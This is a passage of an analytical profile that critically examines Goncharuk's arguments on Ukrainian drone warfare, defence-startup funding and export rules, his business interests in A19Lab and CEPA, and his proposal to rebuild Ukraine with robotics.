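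Goncharuk is right that the price of one drone is misleading. But even $10,000 is very little to spend to destroy a tank, so a low hit rate doesn't show that FPV drones are a poor purchase. The low hit rate may matter more for the crews, who have to fly 20 missions instead of four, often within reach of Russian fire.

Other evidence makes his range plausible. In Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia*, Max Makarchuk, head of AI at Brave1, the state platform that funds and connects defence-technology companies, said that the share of drones hitting their targets was constantly falling. According to Low's summary of the CSIS study, autonomous navigation makes a strike three to four times more likely to succeed. Since a hit rate can't exceed 100 percent, the rate without autonomous navigation must have been at most a third, or a quarter if the gain was fourfold.

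A guidance system could therefore pay for itself quickly. Makarchuk put the cost of a simple one at about $150 per drone, which would raise the price in the example above from $500 to $650. The army would break even if the hit rate rose from 20 to 26 percent. If it tripled to 60 percent, the cost per tank would fall from $10,000 to about $4,300.

In practice, many of these systems disappointed. Viktor Sakharchuk, who runs the drone-software company Twist Robotics, told Euromaidan Press that Ukraine first used AI-guided drones on a large scale in March 2024, but interest had collapsed by June. He said a company had sold cheap kits without training, and soldiers concluded the technology didn't work. Sakharchuk had a reason to blame a competitor, but soldiers complained too. One commander said the software made errors among trees and could mistake a shiny puddle for a vehicle.

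Goncharuk, who has spent most of his career on machine vision, conceded to Euromaidan Press that optical fibre had turned out "far more effective than AI-based targeting". This fits poorly with his claim on War on the Rocks that Ukraine made "few efforts" to get round jamming. Over 100 Ukrainian companies were working on guidance, according to Euromaidan Press. But too many of them worked separately on the same difficult problem, while Russia chose an easy solution and produced it in bulk. This supports his argument for concentrating effort better than his claim that Ukraine hardly tried.

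### Was Brave1 too small?

Goncharuk describes Brave1 as "essentially an events organizer" with a loose network of mentors. By 2025, he writes, it had paid out only about $8 million in grants and helped companies attract around $25 million from private investors. Together, these sums are about what a Silicon Valley startup might raise in one early round.

His own chapter gives a different picture of the funding, with 84 grants worth $1.53 million in 2023 and a planned budget of more than $39 million for 2024. Either Brave1 spent only a small part of that budget or the $8 million figure is incomplete, and the article doesn't explain the difference. Grants were also never the state's main way of paying for drones. According to the chapter, Ukraine's 2024 budget set aside about $1.1 billion for unmanned systems, more than a hundred times the grants he counts. A small grant programme can still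 be useful if it gets a prototype to the point where the army will buy it.

Brave1 has had some success by that measure. Odessa Journal's *From battlefield to algorithms* reports more than 300 AI developments registered on the platform and more than 70 AI and computer-vision systems in active use at the front, but doesn't specify how many of the 70 came through Brave1. Tregub, in *The AI Frontier*, credits the platform with cutting approval time for new technology from five years to a month. Goncharuk gives the earlier approval time for drones as one year, which suggests a smaller but still large improvement.

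His complaint that nobody was planning has better support. In an earlier study of Ukraine's military AI, CSIS found no long-term strategy for developing it and attributed this partly to limited management capacity in government, which more grants would not have fixed.

### Does Russia's system scale better?

According to Goncharuk, Russia has relied on a few large companies that keep improving a small number of weapons, such as the Geran, its version of the Iranian Shahed attack drone. These companies add better electronics and AI to a standard design, which makes mass production easier. He also points to China, where top engineers work for companies such as the drone maker DJI, and commercial sales keep production running in peacetime.

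This is plausible for a long-range drone that a factory can build in one form for years, but less so for FPV drones, whose makers have to respond quickly when the enemy changes its jamming. Goncharuk gives no hit rate for Russian FPV drones, so his figures can't show that central control produced better drones. Russia also has a larger economy and military budget, and might have out-produced Ukraine under either system. Its drone industry also has a weakness, because production still depends on Western components, according to the Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service.

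Ukraine may be able to get some of the benefits of standardisation without relying on a few big manufacturers. The guidance modules in CSIS's later study fit both small FPV drones and long-range ones. If many workshops install the same module, they can keep building different drones without each repeating the most difficult engineering.

Other writers have drawn a different lesson from the war, though they partly agree with Goncharuk. Phachulia (2026), in *Innovation Under Fire*, presents Ukraine as an example for European security because it has cut development times from years to weeks or even days. The Kyiv School of Economics' *Rethinking European Security in the Face of the Russian Threat* (2025) argues that Europe can learn from Ukraine how to deter Russia at lower cost, for instance by using cheap interceptor drones alongside traditional air defence, but it doesn't propose giving up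 expensive weapons. Goncharuk accepts that Western armies should learn from Ukraine's flexibility and its testing at the front, but he rejects the idea that hundreds of startups can replace a planned defence industry.

He had been more favourable to the Ukrainian model a year earlier. At the end of his chapter, he advised even advanced countries not to underestimate decentralisation and volunteer efforts, and suggested studying how they could help elsewhere. He also warned that the variety of systems made integration difficult, and by 2025 this had become his main point. Russia's success with fibre-optic drones probably contributed to the change.

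Goncharuk also had interests in the subject. The note under the article lists his seat on the innovation board of Ukroboronprom, the state arms conglomerate, but doesn't mention A19Lab, although Euromaidan Press identified him as its chief executive at around the same time. A19Lab develops autonomous systems, so it could gain if governments put more money into the long-term engineering he recommends. Readers should have been told about this interest, though it is no reason to dismiss his argument.

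Ukraine has since moved some way towards central direction. In March 2026 the Defence Ministry opened a Defence AI Centre, called A1, to speed up the army's use of AI. The title of an LB.ua interview with its head, Danylo Tsvok, *The question is not how to achieve 100% autonomy* (2026), suggests that he is wary of technology for its own sake. He expects AI systems to join soon into a single network overseeing the battlefield, according to the Reuters report in ThePrint. Ukraine now has more than 2,000 arms manufacturers and military technology firms, according to Small Wars Journal (2026), and such a network will be useful only if their products can connect to it.

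## What does he do and argue for now?

Since leaving Qualcomm in 2022, Goncharuk has invested in startups and founded A19Lab. In 2026 he published two articles with CEPA, the Washington think-tank. One explains why founders of defence companies stay in Europe, and the other proposes rebuilding Ukraine with AI and robots.

### Investments and A19Lab

On Mentory, Goncharuk lists two roles that began in October 2022. The first is investor and board member at A1V Lab, a "venture builder" that starts companies itself instead of only buying shares in them. It works on AI and augmented reality for finance, productivity and security. Web searches turn up nothing else about it. The second is investor in defence startups, but he doesn't name them or say how much he has invested. Secrecy makes sense for companies whose workshops Russia might attack, but outsiders can't judge his record as an investor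 without those details.

Most public information about A19Lab comes from its job advert, *Senior Control Engineer* (2026). The company offered at least $4,000, presumably a month, for an engineer to work in Kyiv, Warsaw or remotely. The engineer would model flying machines and write flight controllers, the software that turns a chosen course into commands for the motors. Candidates needed experience in sensor fusion, which combines readings from several sensors into one estimate of position and movement. Computer vision, the speciality of Augmented Pixels, was only a plus. A19Lab was therefore probably working on drone flight control as well as computer vision, but it would share the "real details" only in person.

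The advert describes the "main investor" as someone who recently sold a company in autonomous navigation, and links to coverage of the Qualcomm deal, so Goncharuk seems to be paying for much of the work himself. It also carries a tag that on Ukrainian job sites usually means the employer can have staff exempted from mobilisation. Only employers that the state considers critical can do this, so officials may have thought the work important. A19Lab was advertising the post by February 2026, and the vacancy has since closed. Web searches don't turn up a product, a customer, an outside investor or the website named in the advert.

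### His place at CEPA

Goncharuk is a member of CEPA's Business Leadership Council, a group of business people who advise the think-tank. CEPA's *Business Leadership Council* page lists him as a member but not a founding one. When CEPA launched the council, it wrote that members serve voluntarily and have no part in running the institution. They receive briefings from its experts and invitations to private dinners with political and business leaders. In return, CEPA expects them to help with ideas, recruitment and "financial support".

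This makes Goncharuk a supporter of the think-tank that publishes him rather than one of its researchers. CEPA says it keeps its work intellectually independent and its authors speak for themselves. The notes under his articles list both his council seat and his job at A19Lab, which is better disclosure than he made on War on the Rocks in 2025. But few readers will know that council members are expected to support CEPA financially.

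### Why defence founders stay in Europe

In *Why Defense Startups Choose Europe Over America*, published by CEPA in June 2026, Goncharuk argued that the United States is driving away the people who build the most useful new weapons. Ambitious European founders of civilian software companies still move there, but founders of defence companies keep their engineers and intellectual property in places like Tallinn, Warsaw or Kyiv, and at most set up an American holding company to raise money. His examples are the missile maker Destinus, the drone-software company Swarmer and London-based Uforce.

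He puts much of the blame on the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the American rules on arms exports. For example, a Delaware company might write software that guides attack drones, employ engineers in Kyiv and have a buyer in Estonia. If the software is covered by the US Munitions List, the government's list of military goods and technology, the company has to register with the State Department. It also generally needs permission to send the designs to its own engineers in Kyiv, because sharing technical data with foreigners counts as an export. It needs permission again to sell to Estonia, and the Estonian buyer would need American consent to pass the product on to Ukraine. Goncharuk calls this a "cage" for a founder whose customers are all in Europe.

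If an Estonian company employs the same engineers and uses no American technology, ITAR mostly doesn't apply, even if American investors own some of the shares. This is why the thin holding company is attractive. But under the same rules, an American citizen or permanent resident who helps a foreign company design a weapon may need a licence wherever he works. The article leaves this out, though it could matter to American founders with engineers in Kyiv or Warsaw. Founders in Europe face export controls too, since EU countries license arms exports and Ukraine blocked most of its own for much of the war.

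Goncharuk's other main argument is about public money. He writes that the NATO Innovation Fund, a €1 billion venture fund, "pointedly excludes" the United States, Canada and France. All three are missing from the NATO Innovation Fund's (2023) list of participating countries, but nothing there suggests that anyone turned them away. The participating governments provide the money, and a startup must have its headquarters in one of their 24 countries to receive it, according to the NATO Innovation Fund's *Connect with us* page. Ukraine isn't one of them, so the fund gives founders a reason to choose Tallinn or Warsaw over Kyiv.

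He is more accurate about SAFE, the EU's €150 billion defence programme, but he overstates how closed it is when he writes that a startup with American roots "cannot meaningfully access any of it". SAFE lends money to EU governments for joint arms purchases, so a startup benefits only by winning a contract or subcontract. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/1106* (2025) requires contractors to be based and managed in the EU, Ukraine or a few associated countries, and not to be controlled by an outside country or company. Control means "decisive influence", so a minority stake held by an American fund needn't disqualify a startup. Even a foreign-controlled company can take part if it has passed an investment screening or offers approved guarantees, as CMS explains.

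Under the same rules, if the thin American holding company he describes owns the European business, it may well count as outside control, and the business would then need the screening or the guarantees. A founder who wants both American capital and SAFE contracts would do better to keep the parent company in Europe and sell minority stakes to Americans.

One SAFE requirement supports his argument more than he realises. According to Santopinto's *The EU’s SAFE rearmament programme and its potential consequences*, Europeans must control the design of complex equipment and be able to change it without asking a foreign government. A component covered by ITAR, the American export rules, can make that impossible, so ITAR can cost a company European sales as well as legal fees.

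EDIP, a smaller EU programme for the defence industry, has a similar bar on foreign control and similar exceptions, according to *EDIP at a glance* (2025). Goncharuk seems to have confused the two budgets when he puts the European Defence Fund's at €1.5 billion, which is the size of EDIP's. The fund has more than €7 billion for 2021–27.

### Is America really losing?

Investment figures don't show an American decline. According to the German Marshall Fund's *Guidelines for Advancing Transatlantic Defense Tech Collaboration* (2026), defence startups in the United States raised $14.2 billion in 2025, nearly three times as much as the year before. European startups raised almost $9 billion, more than a third of it from American investors. Goncharuk could reply that he is worried about where companies put their technology, not where they get their money. But American investors will share in the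 profits of European companies, so the loss to the United States is smaller than he suggests.

He also wrote that foreign founders have "almost no real access" to American government money. But the German Marshall Fund found that the five leading European defence startups have won eight contracts with the US government, and that two of the five have opened factories in the US. Several of these contracts went through American subsidiaries, so a company can keep its main technology in Europe and sell to the Pentagon through a separate American business. Setting one up takes money and lawyers, so his claim may still hold for a ten-person startup.

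His evidence that founders are staying away consists of three companies and his own conversations. He doesn't count the founders who did move, so the article doesn't show how common the pattern is. His comparison with civilian software is also weak. He writes that European regulation, "GDPR above all", pushed ambitious founders to America, but GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, took effect only in 2018, three years after Goncharuk moved his own headquarters to Palo Alto for other reasons.

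He has a stake in this debate because looser ITAR rules or easier access to American contracts could directly help A19Lab, which has looked for engineers in Kyiv and Warsaw. He probably also knows the problem from his own work.

### Rebuilding Ukraine with robots

Goncharuk (2026) turned from weapons to construction in *Rebuilding Ukraine*, published on 28 October. English-language news searches turn up nothing by him since. He argued that Ukraine lacks the workers and industry to rebuild by old methods, so it must either use far more technology or let Chinese companies do the work. He wants Western and Ukrainian builders to invest in startups now and test the startups' products on real sites, so that competitive machines are ready in two years.

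He estimates that reconstruction will cost $590 billion or more over a decade. UNDP's *Updated Ukraine Recovery and Reconstruction Needs Assessment Released* (2026) gives a similar official estimate of almost $588 billion, nearly three times Ukraine's yearly economic output. He writes that the country lacks up to 800,000 construction workers and can absorb only $15–25 billion a year. That would be $150–250 billion over ten years, about a quarter to two-fifths of the need.

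The gap is probably smaller, because he seems to have misread his source. In *Reconstruction of Ukraine*, a paper for Commerzbank, Weidensteiner (2025) estimated that foreign aid would come to $20–25 billion a year, about half of the need. Ukraine would have to find the other half, which would bring the total to $40–50 billion a year.

| Spending per year | Total over ten years | Share of $590 billion | Years to finish |
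|---|---|---|---|
| $15 billion (Goncharuk, low) | $150 billion | 25% | 39 |
| $25 billion (Goncharuk, high) | $250 billion | 42% | 24 |
| $40 billion (Weidensteiner, low) | $400 billion | 68% | 15 |
| $50 billion (Weidensteiner, high) | $500 billion | 85% | 12 |

Ukraine may not manage its half, which would take more than a tenth of its current output every year. But the EBRD, a development bank, has described a five-year recovery with about $50 billion a year from abroad alone. Nobody knows the limit, which will depend on how many workers return and how well the state runs its projects.

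Technology could help, but by Goncharuk's own figures it would not close the gap he describes. He writes that robotics and AI already cut costs by more than 20 percent and building times by 20 to 50 percent. The McKinsey report he links for this is about modular construction, in which factories make sections of a building and crews assemble them on site. Even if every project became 20 percent cheaper, the bill would still be $472 billion, nearly twice his upper limit for the decade. Much of the money will also go on goods such as transformers and farm equipment, which construction robots don't supply. The robots can't replace steel either, and Goncharuk reports that Russian strikes have cut Ukraine's steel production by more than half.

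### Are Chinese contractors the only alternative?

According to the source he links for the missing 800,000 workers, however, razomua.media's *258 billion hrn in construction and 800 thousand missing hands*, Ukraine can't expand construction without migrants, most realistically from Central and South Asia, and automation would reduce the need for labour by only 10 to 20 percent. The industry employed about 600,000 people before the invasion and has lost 30 to 50 percent of them. If it needs 800,000 more, the full workforce would be 1.1 to 1.2 million. Automation would replace at most about 240,000 of those workers, leaving more than half a million jobs vacant. The site gives no basis for its 10 to 20 percent estimate, and robots may improve quickly, but they would have to improve a lot to make migrants unnecessary.

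Ukrainian and European contractors could hire those migrants without handing the work to China. Refugees and demobilised soldiers could also fill some of the jobs, as Weidensteiner expects. In August 2026 Ukraine's builders presented a plan to train veterans, displaced people and women for the trade, according to EEAS's *Roadmap for Skilled Workforce Provision in Ukraine’s Construction Sector 2026–2030 presented*. The average wage in Poland is nearly four times Ukraine's, according to OSW's *High unemployment and labour shortages* (2026), so many of the Ukrainian builders who have settled there will stay.

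Low wages also make robots harder to justify financially. The average Ukrainian wage was about $670 a month at the end of 2025, or $8,000 a year. A $100,000 machine that does the work of two people would take about six years to pay for itself in Ukraine, but less than two in Poland. Robots will become a better investment as workers become scarcer. Construction costs rose 18 percent in the first half of 2026, three times as fast as overall prices, according to the Confederation of Builders of Ukraine's *The Ukrainian Construction Market is Growing but Faces a Labor Shortage* (2026).

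A high-tech reconstruction could easily end up using Chinese machines, since China installs more industrial robots each year than the rest of the world combined. If Ukraine and its partners want to avoid dependence on China, they will need rules on who may bid and where equipment comes from, whatever the level of technology. The EU has already written such rules for weapons in SAFE.

The case for trying new methods is still good, and others make it besides Goncharuk. *Rebuilding Ukraine* (Coste and Tetyora, 2025), a report for the World Bank Group's private-sector arm, covers investment in innovative building materials and methods for the country. Pilot projects cost little next to a bill of $590 billion. Clearing mines and rubble, officially estimated to cost almost $28 billion, is an especially good place to start, because a robot that keeps people away from explosives is worth having even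 if it saves no money.

Goncharuk would be well placed to benefit from such spending. He recommends drones for surveying and inspection and robots for manual work, and A19Lab develops autonomous systems for both. The company does not appear to have a product for construction, but it could adapt its drone software to inspect bridges or survey sites.
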